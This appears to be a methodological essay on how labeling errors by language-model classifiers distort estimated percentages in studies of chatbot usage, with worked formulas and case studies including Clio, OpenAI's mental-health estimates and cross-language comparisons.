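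Drawing one message from each conversation loses information even if the classifier labels that message correctly. If a user makes a request in only one of 40 messages, that message has a 2.5% chance of being drawn. Researchers can still estimate the share of messages that make such a request, because the other 39 should count too, but they can't tell how many conversations contain one. If 2.5% of the sampled messages ask for medical advice, every conversation might contain one such message in 40, or 2.5% of the conversations might consist entirely of them. Researchers would need several messages from each conversation to distinguish these cases.

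### Missing images, replies and history

Some evidence never reaches the classifier because the log is incomplete. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, used a language model to score customer-service chats on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao for customers' emotions and the effort of workers who took over from an AI agent. Two research assistants scored 500 chats for each measure, and the model agreed with their consensus on 87% to 100% of chats, depending on the measure.

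In some of the remaining disagreements, the model lacked evidence. One customer couldn't pay, sent a screenshot of the error and later wrote that the suggested solutions hadn't worked. The log contained neither the image nor the worker's last reply. The model scored the worker as not proactive. The human annotators inferred from experience that the worker had been proactive, which may be right but was a guess about the missing text.

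In their main discussion, Wang and colleagues expect such errors to add random noise rather than systematic bias, but their table of examples describes incomplete logs as a source of "systematic measurement bias". The table's description fits this example better. Their prompts told the model to give lower scores when there was too little evidence, so missing replies should mostly make workers look less proactive than they were. The effect on the overall average was probably small, since the model agreed with the annotators on 95% of the proactivity scores.

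In another case, a customer asked why a payment function had worked for a first order but not for later ones. The model, which had no access to earlier interactions, labeled the message as slightly annoyed, while the annotators read it as a neutral question.

Supplying that kind of history can improve labels considerably. In the study of early adopters, GPT-4o-mini first read all of a user's sampled conversations and summarized the person's job or studies, with advice on labeling their conversations. It then labeled each conversation using both the summary and the full text. The researchers report a "large increase in accuracy" on their development set, but not its size. In their own labeling, they had also found that reading several conversations often clarified an individual one. For example, a practice question in accounting is easier to label if the user has also asked about invoices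 for clients.

This is consistent with the data processing inequality because the classifier still read the whole conversation it was labeling, and the summary only added information from other conversations.

A mistake in the user summary can affect many labels at once. If the summary describes a bookkeeper as a student, the classifier may label all of the bookkeeper's practice questions as schooling. Among people who ever used the chatbot for schooling, 58% used it mostly for that. The equivalent figure for leisure was 31%. Students may really use chatbots mostly for schooling, but the user summaries could also have made each person's conversations look more alike than they were.

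### Minimum cluster sizes

Clio removes information again after clustering, when it discards small clusters. Anthropic doesn't publish the minimum sizes. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio's privacy protections, gives the example of discarding clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. With that minimum, a behavior found in 30 of 100,000 conversations would disappear if those 30 formed their own cluster. In a sample of a million, about 300 conversations would show the same behavior, and their cluster could be kept. The behavior would then seem new, although only the sample size had changed.

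A larger sample doesn't help if too few people are involved. If one person had 500 conversations about an unusual task, Clio would still discard the cluster because they all came from one account. Rare conversations can also end up in a larger cluster on a related subject, where they count toward the total but may not be mentioned in the title.

Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove that a behavior is absent and isn't suited to finding a single case of extreme misuse. For its own safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and restricts the results to a few authorized employees.

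Discarding clusters, like leaving out uncertain cases, raises the published shares of the remaining clusters if researchers calculate percentages from only what is left. OpenAI avoids this in its results on work activities by combining activities with fewer than 100 users into a group called "Suppressed". Readers can't see what the group contains, but its messages still count toward the total.

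## How labeling errors distort estimated percentages

Vague categories, missing text and misread messages all cause the classifier to miss some members of a category and wrongly include some non-members. Anyone who knows the classifier's sensitivity and specificity and the category's true prevalence can calculate how far these errors shift a published percentage.

### Calculating the apparent prevalence

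Suppose a share *p* of conversations truly belongs to a category. The classifier finds a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity, *Se*. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, doesn't belong, and the classifier wrongly includes a fraction equal to its false positive rate, 1 − *Sp*, where *Sp* is the specificity. The apparent prevalence is the sum of the two:

apparent prevalence = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)

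For the tutoring classifier, this gives 0.80 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 12.5%, the same figure as in the table of errors.

The tutoring estimate was a quarter too high. For a rare category, a better classifier can do much worse. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.2%, the sensitivity 0.90 and the specificity 0.99:

apparent prevalence = 0.90 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 99.8% = 1.18%

Suppose 200 of 100,000 conversations belong to a category. The classifier finds 180 of them but also flags 998 of the 99,800 others, so 85% of its flags are wrong. The resulting estimate is 1.18%, about six times the true 0.2%. Finding all 200 would raise the estimate slightly, to 1.20%, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would lower it to 0.28%. If no conversations belonged to the category, the classifier would still flag 1% of them.

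Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content violating a given policy. Every day, the company samples content that users saw and has a language model label it. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if the true share is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes the estimate 90% too high, even when the model misses a tenth of the violations. If it missed half of them, the estimate would still be 50% too high. They therefore write their prompts to minimize false positives while keeping the share of violations the model catches above a set level.

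Experts who review wrongly flagged items at Pinterest usually find borderline material, so a figure inflated by them may still partly reflect what users experienced. Dobi and colleagues still count these items as errors because the published figure is supposed to follow the written policy.

### When the errors cancel

A percentage is exactly right when the classifier misses as many members as it wrongly includes non-members. Setting (1 − *Se*) × *p* equal to (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*) and solving for *p* gives the prevalence at which this happens:

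*p* = (1 − *Sp*) / ((1 − *Se*) + (1 − *Sp*))

For the classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, false positives and false negatives cancel when the true prevalence is 0.01 / 0.11, or about 9%. The classifier overstates the prevalence of rarer categories and understates that of more common ones. For example, a true prevalence of 30% would appear as 27.7%.

Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a percentage is right. In the rare-category example, 99% of labels are correct, but the percentage is six times too high. A classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 70% gets 30% of its labels wrong, yet it reports exactly 50% if half of all conversations belong to the category. The match is a coincidence, since the same classifier would report 34% if the true prevalence were 10%.

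Real classifiers can also be accurate and still bias an estimate. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) compared tools, including language models, that infer people's demographic traits from their names. The tool with the highest accuracy on the names it labeled also produced the largest bias in an estimated age gap.

### Recall divided by precision

Researchers often report precision and recall (another name for sensitivity) instead of specificity. These two figures are enough to tell how far off a count is. The number of correct flags equals the number of flags times precision. It also equals the true number of members times recall. Setting these equal and rearranging gives

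apparent count / true count = recall / precision

For tutoring, recall divided by precision is 0.80 / 0.64 = 1.25, which matches the ratio of the 125 messages labeled as tutoring to the 100 that belonged there. The count is right when recall and precision are equal, even if both are low.

The F1 score combines precision and recall, but it doesn't show whether a classifier's count is too high or too low. A classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.60 has an F1 of 0.72 and counts 50% too many members of a category. Swapping the two values leaves F1 unchanged, but the count is then a third too low.

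Precision changes with prevalence, so a precision measured on a test set where the category is common can't be used in this formula for ordinary traffic. The classifier from the rare-category example would have a precision of 99% at a prevalence of 50%, but only 15% at 0.2%.

### Differences between percentages

Many published findings compare two percentages, such as the shares of work messages in two years. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write the formula for apparent prevalence in a form that makes the effect on such comparisons easy to see:

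apparent prevalence = (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) × *p* + (1 − *Sp*)

The quantity in the first brackets is Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a useless one. If the error rates are the same in both groups, the last term is too, and it disappears when one percentage is subtracted from the other:

apparent difference = *J* × true difference

The tutoring classifier has a *J* of 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.75. If tutoring makes up 10% of messages in one month and 20% in another, the estimates will be 12.5% and 20%, a difference of 7.5 points instead of 10. The same error could mean that ChatGPT's work share fell by more than the published drop from 47% to 27%. With the sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 95% assumed for work messages earlier, *J* would be 0.65 and the true fall would be about 31 points.

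Labeling errors can shrink ratios far more than differences. The classifier in the rare example has a *J* of 0.89, so the apparent prevalence changes by 89% of any absolute change in the true prevalence. But if the true prevalence doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%, the apparent prevalence rises from 1.18% to 1.36%, a relative increase of 15%.

As long as *J* is positive, equal error rates can't reverse a difference or create one. Unequal error rates can do both.

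### More than two categories

When a classifier chooses among several categories, every pair of categories can have its own error rate. A confusion matrix lists them all. In this invented example, the reference labels divide 1,000 conversations into writing, information and advice:

| | Reference: writing | Reference: information | Reference: advice | Classifier's total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
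| Classifier: writing | 450 | 15 | 10 | 475 |
| Classifier: information | 20 | 225 | 10 | 255 |
| Classifier: advice | 30 | 60 | 180 | 270 |
| Reference total | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 |

The classifier labels 85.5% of the conversations correctly, but its labels make advice appear more common than information, when information is actually 1.5 times as common as advice. This happens mainly because it labels 60 information requests as advice.

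The general formula adds up the contributions from every true category. If *p*ᵢ is the true share of category *i* and *m*ᵢⱼ is the fraction of its members that the classifier puts in category *j*, then

apparent share of *j* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ × *m*ᵢⱼ

For advice, this is 50% × 0.06 + 30% × 0.20 + 20% × 0.90 = 27%.

The false positive rate for advice depends on what the other conversations are about, because the classifier mislabels 20% of information requests as advice but only 6% of writing requests. Suppose information grows from 30% to 50% of conversations and writing shrinks from 50% to 30%, while advice stays at 20%. The apparent share of advice would rise from 27.0% to 29.8%, and readers would see growing demand for advice even though neither that demand nor the classifier had changed.

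### A judge that missed most defects

When false positives are few, low sensitivity makes the estimated percentage much too low. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model graded each conversation, and an automated gate decided whether it passed. Human reviewers then read the transcripts. In one batch they found nine recurring problems, two of which the gate had caught. Across several batches combined, the gate caught about 18% of the problems they found.

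If a classifier finds a fifth of all defects and has no false positives, the reported defect rate is a fifth of the true rate. Zhang and colleagues did not measure specificity, however, and false positives raise the reported rate. With a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 95%, false positives and missed defects cancel out at a prevalence of about 6%, and the classifier would overstate the rate of any rarer defect.

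In another batch of 100 conversations, the gate reported no failures, while the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. A reported rate of zero is compatible with almost any true rate if the sensitivity could also be zero. In this case, the main fault was in the gate's rules and the grading form rather than the model's reading. The model noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate failed a conversation only when the agent gave no response or broke a fixed rule, regardless of the model's notes. The grading form also had no category for problems with the cart or the order confirmation. The model wrote 114 notes about such problems, and 113 ended up under "brand voice".

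The one-in-five figure probably doesn't apply to other systems, because the conversations came from a program that generated many difficult, multi-step orders. Zhang and colleagues expect the gate to catch relatively more on ordinary traffic.

### Published rates of rare behavior

False positives matter most for claims about rare and worrying behavior. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied these rates by 800 million users to get about 560,000 people with possible psychotic symptoms and 1.2 million with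 suicidal tendencies or emotional dependence.

OpenAI published no sensitivity, specificity or precision for these estimates, but it explains in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. In the same project, clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, but this doesn't measure whether the system had identified the right users.

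In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for Claude conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could distort users' beliefs or lead users to hand over moral judgments and personal decisions. Claude rated about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on seven scales, from none to severe. It rated 0.076% of them as having severe potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs and 300,000 with signs of a severely vulnerable user.

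If a classifier flags 0.01% of messages, its false positive rate is at most about 0.01%, because wrong flags can't outnumber all flags. A critic therefore can't dismiss the figure by assuming a specificity of 99%, because such a classifier would have flagged around 1% of messages. But at a specificity of 99.99%, every flag could still be wrong. The table shows the specificity at which every flag would be wrong, and the specificity needed for half or nine-tenths of the flags to be right. It treats the published rates as the shares that the classifiers flagged, though OpenAI does not state whether it adjusted its estimates.

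| Published rate | Every flag wrong | Half right | Nine-tenths right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychosis or mania, 0.01% of messages | 99.99% | 99.995% | 99.999% |
| Emotional reliance, 0.03% of messages | 99.97% | 99.985% | 99.997% |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent, 0.05% of messages | 99.95% | 99.975% | 99.995% |
| Severe distortion of beliefs, 0.076% of conversations | 99.92% | 99.96% | 99.99% |
| Severe vulnerability, 0.33% of conversations | 99.67% | 99.83% | 99.97% |

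The labels alone aren't enough to tell which column applies. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) makes the general point that a model's labels don't determine the true prevalence on their own, although assuming limits on sensitivity or specificity narrows the range of possible values.

The true rates could also be higher than the published ones. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across messages or hidden in ordinary conversation. If its classifier found only half of the real cases and had no false positives, the true rates would be twice the published ones.

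### From messages to users

OpenAI's figures for users may be even more sensitive to false positives, because each user sends many messages. Chatterji and colleagues report more than 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, which works out at about 26 messages per user per week. If one flagged message is enough to count a user, and false positives occur independently across messages, a false positive rate of 0.0014% would wrongly count about 0.036% of users, about half of the published 0.07%.

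The published rates give some evidence against purely random errors. If 10,000 users each send 26 messages in a week and 0.01% of messages are flagged, there are about 26 flagged messages. Spread over the 7 users who show signs of psychosis or mania, that is about four each, or roughly two to six allowing for rounding. Independent errors would almost never affect the same user twice in a week. However, repeated errors in one conversation could produce the same pattern. For example, a novelist writing dialogue for a delusional character might trigger several false flags.

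### How the disempowerment labels were tested

Sharma and colleagues published much more about their classifier's errors than OpenAI did. One person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 matched 74% of them exactly and came within one level on 96%.

The second figure is almost no help in judging the severe rates, because a moderate case labeled severe still counts as within one level. The 0.076% rate corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If 570 of them were really moderate, the rate of correct flags would be half the published rate, but all 570 errors would still count as within one level. Sharma and colleagues grouped 7,200 conversations that Claude had rated moderate or severe for distorting beliefs. If those were all the conversations with such ratings, mislabeling about 9% of the truly moderate conversations as severe would be enough to produce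 570 errors.

The test was also too small to establish a high specificity. When a test finds no errors in *n* items, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is about 3/*n* (the rule of three). Each scale had only 50 ratings, so even a perfect result would be consistent with a false positive rate as high as about 6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.04% would require checking about 7,500 non-severe conversations and finding no false positives.

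The results include some false positives. The "authority projection" scale was meant to find users who treat the chatbot as their superior, but it also flagged many users who did the opposite and made the chatbot call them "Master". This reversed relationship was the second most common of the five kinds in the flagged clusters.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as users acting on a false belief that Claude had supported. They found this in 0.048% of conversations, with a 95% interval of 0.045% to 0.052% that covers only sampling error. They adjusted this classifier's prompt until its labels agreed with their judgment on a handful of real examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many spurious detections. The low detection rate does limit the false positive rate, but a false positive rate of 0.048%, which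 is low by any ordinary standard, could still account for the whole result. They call the estimate a likely lower bound because users may never return to report harm, but false positives push the estimate up.

They caution that their results are not high-precision estimates, but the comparisons between subjects are more reliable. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those about software development. If the error rates were the same for both subjects, false positives could explain most of the software figure but not the difference between the two.

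### Checking the flags a second time

Labeling in two stages can reduce the rare-category problem. Sharma and colleagues first had a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discard conversations that seemed irrelevant, then sent the remaining 7.35% to Opus. A false positive now occurs only if Haiku keeps a conversation and Opus then flags it wrongly, so Opus can be less specific. For half of the severe flags on distorted beliefs to be right, Opus needs a specificity of about 99.5% on the conversations it receives, instead of 99.96% on all conversations.

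This is a large improvement, but conversations that pass the first stage tend to resemble the category and are probably harder to judge. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of them as severe, those errors would equal 0.07% of all conversations, nearly the whole published rate. Screening also loses real cases. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Haiku discarded 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on any scale. Sharma and colleagues suggest that screening may reduce false positives, but they did not measure this.

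Asking the same model again helps only a little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Zhang and Martinez (2025) found in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* that ten ratings from one model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. A panel of different models can do better. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, two of the three models on a panel tied for the lowest false positive rate. A majority vote of all three had the same rate and found more violations than either of those two models.

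Researchers can also count only the classifier's high-confidence flags. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used a language model to find private disclosures in posts by AI agents. People checked 600 flagged posts and confirmed 88% of the high-confidence flags but only 59% of the medium-confidence ones. Keeping only the high-confidence flags raised precision from 77% to 88% but discarded 132 of the 463 confirmed disclosures.

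The most direct solution is for people to read the flagged conversations, as Moore and colleagues did for messages flagged as suicidal or violent. A company with too many flags to read could check a random sample. Reading 400 flagged conversations would give the precision to within about 5 percentage points. This is far easier than checking thousands of unflagged conversations to measure a tiny false positive rate. Multiplying the published rate by the precision would give the rate of confirmed cases.

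Confirmed flags leave out the cases that the classifier missed. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) examined 20,000 conversations with a mental-health chatbot. A language model flagged signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and clinicians confirmed the flags. Clinicians also reviewed 600 conversations, chosen at random regardless of flags, for cases in which the whole system had failed to offer crisis resources. If such a review finds no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.5% of all conversations, by the rule of three. For a category as rare as those in the OpenAI and Anthropic studies, there could be several times as many missed cases as confirmed ones, and a sample of 600 might still contain none of them.

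## When errors differ between languages and groups of users

Epidemiologists use the term "differential misclassification" when error rates vary between the groups, periods or conditions that a study compares. Unequal error rates can create, hide or reverse a difference between two groups, whereas equal rates only shrink it.

Suppose users express anger in 5% of conversations in each of two languages. For the first language, the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. For the second, it has 0.80 and 0.95. The apparent rates are

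- first language: 0.90 × 5% + 0.02 × 95% = 6.4%
- second language: 0.80 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 8.75%

Speakers of the second language appear 37% more likely to be angry. The classifier finds a smaller share of their angry conversations, but it also flags 5% of their calm ones, compared with 2% for the first language, and calm conversations are far more common. In the table, these error rates stay the same and only how common anger is in the first language varies.

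| True rate, first language | True rate, second language | Apparent rate, first | Apparent rate, second | Effect |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 5% | 5% | 6.40% | 8.75% | Creates a gap |
| 7.7% | 5% | 8.78% | 8.75% | Hides a gap |
| 6% | 5% | 7.28% | 8.75% | Reverses a gap |

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general formula. Each group has a bias, which is the share of its conversations that the classifier wrongly includes minus the share that it wrongly leaves out:

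bias = (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*) − (1 − *Se*) × *p*

apparent difference = true difference + bias in one group − bias in the other

In the first row of the table, the biases are 1.4 and 3.75 percentage points, which produces the false gap of 2.35 points.

A single accuracy figure for all groups can't show whether errors differ between them. Crayton asked six models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, using six different prompts, and had an automatic scorer flag replies that made unsupported claims about them. On a balanced sample of 288 replies, the scorer's overall F1 was 0.916, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. Each rate is based on only 20 to 38 replies without unsupported claims, so the differences could be due to chance. In a larger test of 300 matched cases, the scorer's rate of unsupported claims was 9.3 percentage points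 higher after a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral one, while the reference labels showed a difference of only 2.3 points. The reference labels came from another language model, so they may contain errors too.

### Why errors differ between languages

Language models learn from much more text in some languages than in others. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* compares the scores of 15 models on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual test of knowledge and reasoning. The models averaged 64.6 in languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1 in languages of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3 in five African languages.

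Labeling a conversation is a different task, but labels also vary between languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested whether models give the same verdict on the same content in different languages. GPT-4o was the most consistent, but its best Fleiss' kappa across languages was 0.54 for yes-or-no judgments and 0.32 for grades. This kind of test needs no human labels, but it can't show which verdict is right. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), the model tested was most consistent (kappa 0.55) on a dataset where it was right only 56% of the time. On another dataset, it was right 74% of the time but much less consistent (kappa 0.24).

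Agreement between models and people also varies by language. A review, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), describes a study in which kappa between people and models averaged 0.31 when they assessed answers one at a time. Agreement was very low for Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi.

The amount of training text is probably not the only cause. *Universal NER v2* (2026) gave three models and human annotators the same instructions for marking the names of people, places and organizations. The models agreed strongly with people on a Greek dataset but poorly on a Czech one. The datasets and annotators also differed, so language may not explain the gap.

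Many users also switch languages within a message. *Neither Here Nor There* (2026) tested small sentiment classifiers on such text. One trained on English scored 0.75 on English but 0.55 on mixed Hindi and English. When trained on mixed text instead, it scored about 0.71 on English and 0.72 on mixed text. The large models that label chatbot logs were trained on far more mixed text, so the gap between their scores on English and mixed text may be smaller.

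Mixed text also makes it harder to tell which group a conversation belongs to. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied ChatGPT use in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They warn that their language-detection software often misidentifies mixed text and Hindi or Urdu written in Latin letters, so they recorded only whether a conversation was in English or, for Brazil, in Portuguese. Some errors remain with this simpler label, and if they are random, they make the two language groups look more alike than they are.

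Another cause is that researchers may design categories around English-speaking users. OpenAI's prompts explain their categories with examples such as a question about who was president after Lincoln. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella grouped conversations without fixed categories, earning money online was among the five largest topics in India and Pakistan. A question about making money from YouTube could reasonably count as work or as personal use. If these borderline requests are more common in one country, the classifier will make more errors there, even if it handles each kind of request equally well everywhere.

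### When annotators read translations

Researchers often can't read all the languages in their data, so they label translations. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a lead annotator first labeled English translations of chatbot replies, and native speakers then corrected those labels against the originals. Both German annotators rejected some labels of praise. For example, "praxisnah" was translated as "practical", which seemed like a compliment in English. Without the native speakers, the German reference labels would have contained too much praise. Kappa between the native speakers was at least 0.80, but starting from the same labels may have raised it.

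The Microsoft study of early adopters also relied on translations. GPT-4o-mini translated the test conversations into English for the two human reviewers and also classified the originals. If it got the same phrase wrong in both steps, the reviewers would have taken the mistranslation as accurate and could have confirmed the wrong label.

Differences in error rates between countries matter because the study's main finding compares countries. Schooling made up a larger share of use in poorer countries (a rank correlation of −0.64 with income), and leisure made up a larger share in richer ones (0.69). The classifier's instructions count formal or structured questions as schooling if they might appear on an assignment. People writing in a second language may phrase questions more formally, so the classifier could mislabel more of the questions they ask out of curiosity as schooling. This is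 only a possibility, and the correlations are strong, but the researchers report agreement only for all countries together. Their 756 test conversations came from 58 users, 16 of them in low-income countries, so a breakdown by income group could have revealed a large difference in error rates.

### Dialect and emotional labels

Researchers found differential errors in toxicity classifiers well before language models took over this work. As *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts, Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in all of them. The reference labels were part of the problem. When Sap and colleagues told annotators a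 tweet's likely dialect, they were less likely to call it offensive. A classifier that copied the original annotators' mistakes would therefore have done well on a test of agreement with human labels.

Newer models have similar problems. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote pairs of texts with the same content in Standard American English and African American English. He had 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answer yes-or-no questions about each version. On average, they labeled messages in African American English as angry 15 percentage points more often and as toxic 9 points more often. All 19 models showed the difference for anger, although it was statistically significant for only nine. The models also labeled introductions in African American English as professional in tone 77 points less often.

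If the same bias applied to chatbot logs, a study of user frustration could report a large gap between groups that were equally frustrated. The gap would probably be smaller in practice, because Törnberg added dialect features systematically and real users may write with fewer of them. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller effect in reward models, which predict which replies people will prefer. The models' accuracy was 4% lower on average for African American English.

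In another test, Törnberg changed only the first names in short biographies. Models labeled people with names common among Black Americans as aggressive about 1 point more often than people with names common among white Americans, a much smaller effect than that of dialect. A privacy filter that deletes names would remove this cue but leave the dialect.

An ordinary validation sample can easily miss such a bias. If 5% of messages are in the dialect, a random sample of 200 contains about ten of them. A false positive rate 9 points higher on those messages would add about one error, which would be hard to notice in the overall accuracy.

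### Clio's accuracy in 15 languages

Tamkin and colleagues broke down the results of Clio's main synthetic test by language, with about 1,300 conversations in each. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English, with Hindi at 94.1% and Arabic at 93.9%.

Clio's accuracy differed by 2.7 points between the best and worst languages. If Clio were equally accurate in every language, chance would typically produce a spread of about 2.3 points across 15 samples this large. The test therefore gives little sign that Clio handles any of these languages worse, at least for conversations like the ones tested.

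But Claude both wrote and processed those conversations. If it is weak in Georgian slang, it will rarely write any, and the test won't show whether Clio can process it correctly. Claude's Georgian may also resemble translated English, with standard spelling and subjects taken from a list of English categories. Real users make typing errors, mix languages and refer to local events. The test could therefore miss the errors that differ most between languages. It also didn't include Bengali, Marathi, Punjabi or Urdu.

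Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to compare real conversations in different languages and found, for instance, that elder care was a more common subject in Japanese and Chinese than in other languages. This may well be true, but the synthetic test can't rule out that Clio assigns family conversations to that subject more readily in Japanese and Chinese. A better test would have native speakers label real conversations in each language.

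### ChatGPT in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella checked their labels in each country they compared. They recruited 1,252 people through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks. These participants donated 202,590 ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5-mini labeled each conversation as work, coursework or personal. It also labeled users' messages as Asking, Doing or Expressing, and each conversation received the most common label among its user messages.

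One researcher labeled a sample of about 50 conversations per country, reading the Urdu and Portuguese ones in English translation. Excluding the ambiguous cases left 194 conversations.

| Country | Kappa: work, coursework or personal | Kappa: Asking, Doing or Expressing | Conversations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| India | 0.90 | 0.51 | 47 |
| Pakistan | 0.84 | 0.53 | 48 |
| Brazil | 0.79 | 0.72 | 50 |
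| Nigeria | 0.76 | 0.44 | 49 |
| All four | 0.82 | 0.55 | 194 |

Agreement was lowest in Nigeria on both sets of labels, even though most Nigerian conversations were in English. A lack of training text in the user's language therefore doesn't easily explain the pattern. The differences could be due to chance.

The first set of labels had about 23 errors in 194 conversations, and 15 of them classified personal conversations as work. Even if the other eight were all work conversations that the model had missed, it would still have counted seven too many conversations as work. If the same held for the full dataset, the true share of work would be roughly 13% to 17%, instead of the reported 21%. This would strengthen the study's main conclusion that personal use is the majority in every country.

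Comparisons between countries are less reliable. The reported personal share was 61.5% in India and 55.0% in Nigeria. The model's accuracy was 94% in India and 84% in Nigeria, so it could have mislabeled personal conversations as work in 2 of the 47 Indian test conversations and 6 of the 49 Nigerian ones. Correcting for errors at those rates would raise the personal shares to about 66% and 67%, nearly eliminating the gap.

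The gender difference in coursework is probably more reliable. In India, coursework made up 26% of women's conversations and 18% of men's. The model labeled coursework better than any other category, with an F1 of about 0.95. Errors could produce the whole eight-point gap only if they were much more common for one gender than the other.

### Why "Expressing" was overcounted

For Expressing, the model's recall was 0.78 but its precision was 0.35. Dividing recall by precision suggests that the model applied this label about 2.2 times as often as it should have. By the end of the study, it labeled roughly a fifth of conversations in every country as Expressing, so the true share may have been closer to a tenth.

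Many of these errors come from an unclear boundary between Expressing and Asking. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella defined Expressing as sharing emotions, statements or reflections. When one of them read 400 conversations with this label, nearly all also contained a request. For example, a user might describe a long-distance relationship and ask whether the age gap would be acceptable in India. The model could label this conversation Expressing because of the story, while the researcher could label it Asking because of the question.

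Such errors could also distort comparisons between languages. In India, 89% of Doing conversations were in English, compared with 69% of Expressing ones. A model that mislabeled Hindi conversations as Expressing more often than English ones would produce this pattern even if users expressed themselves equally in both languages. But when Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared conversations on the same topic, the share in English typically differed by only 0.8 percentage points, so a general language bias is probably not the main cause. There were exceptions. Among casual greetings in Nigeria, for example, 51% of Expressing conversations were in English, compared with 90% of the others.

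### What 50 labels per country can establish

A sample of this size can rule out a complete failure in one country. Even Nigeria, which had the lowest accuracy for work, coursework and personal use, had a 95% interval of about 71% to 91%.

The 10-point gap in the classifier's accuracy between India and Nigeria has an interval from about −3 to 22 points, so the results can't establish that the classifier works equally well everywhere. A study with about 50 conversations from each of two countries would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 20 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

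Stratifying the sample by country guarantees that each country is represented, but a category may still have few conversations in each country. If a fifth of conversations concern work, each country's sample contains about ten of them, and one more missed case lowers the measured sensitivity by about 10 points. Expressing probably has even fewer cases. The smallest counts that match its reported recall and precision are 7 of 9 for recall and 7 of 20 for precision. With those counts, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 57%, and each country would have only about two true Expressing conversations. Even twice as many would be too few to compare sensitivity between countries.

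Crayton estimates that detecting a difference between false positive rates of 20% and 30% takes about 292 conversations outside the category in each group. The false positive rate for work is probably lower, and the same kind of calculation gives about 140 non-work conversations per group for a difference between 5% and 15%. If a fifth of conversations are work, that means labeling about 175 conversations per country, or 700 across four countries.

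### Checking errors in both arms of an experiment

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a check on this scale in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*. They randomly assigned 9,586 new users of the chatbot Agnes to a warm, empathetic persona or a concise, neutral one. A classifier labeled users' messages as carrying out a task, socializing, seeking knowledge or containing nothing substantive.

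Two research assistants labeled 1,600 first sessions, 200 for each combination of persona and classifier label. They didn't know each session's persona or classifier label. They agreed well (kappa 0.842) and settled disagreements by discussion or with a third reviewer. The classifier's error rate was 16.3% for the warm persona and 16.0% for the neutral one. With 800 sessions per persona, the true error rates are unlikely to differ by more than about 4 points.

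However, equal error rates don't guarantee equal bias. In this invented example, 200 of 800 sessions in each arm are truly social, and the classifier makes 80 errors about that category in each arm:

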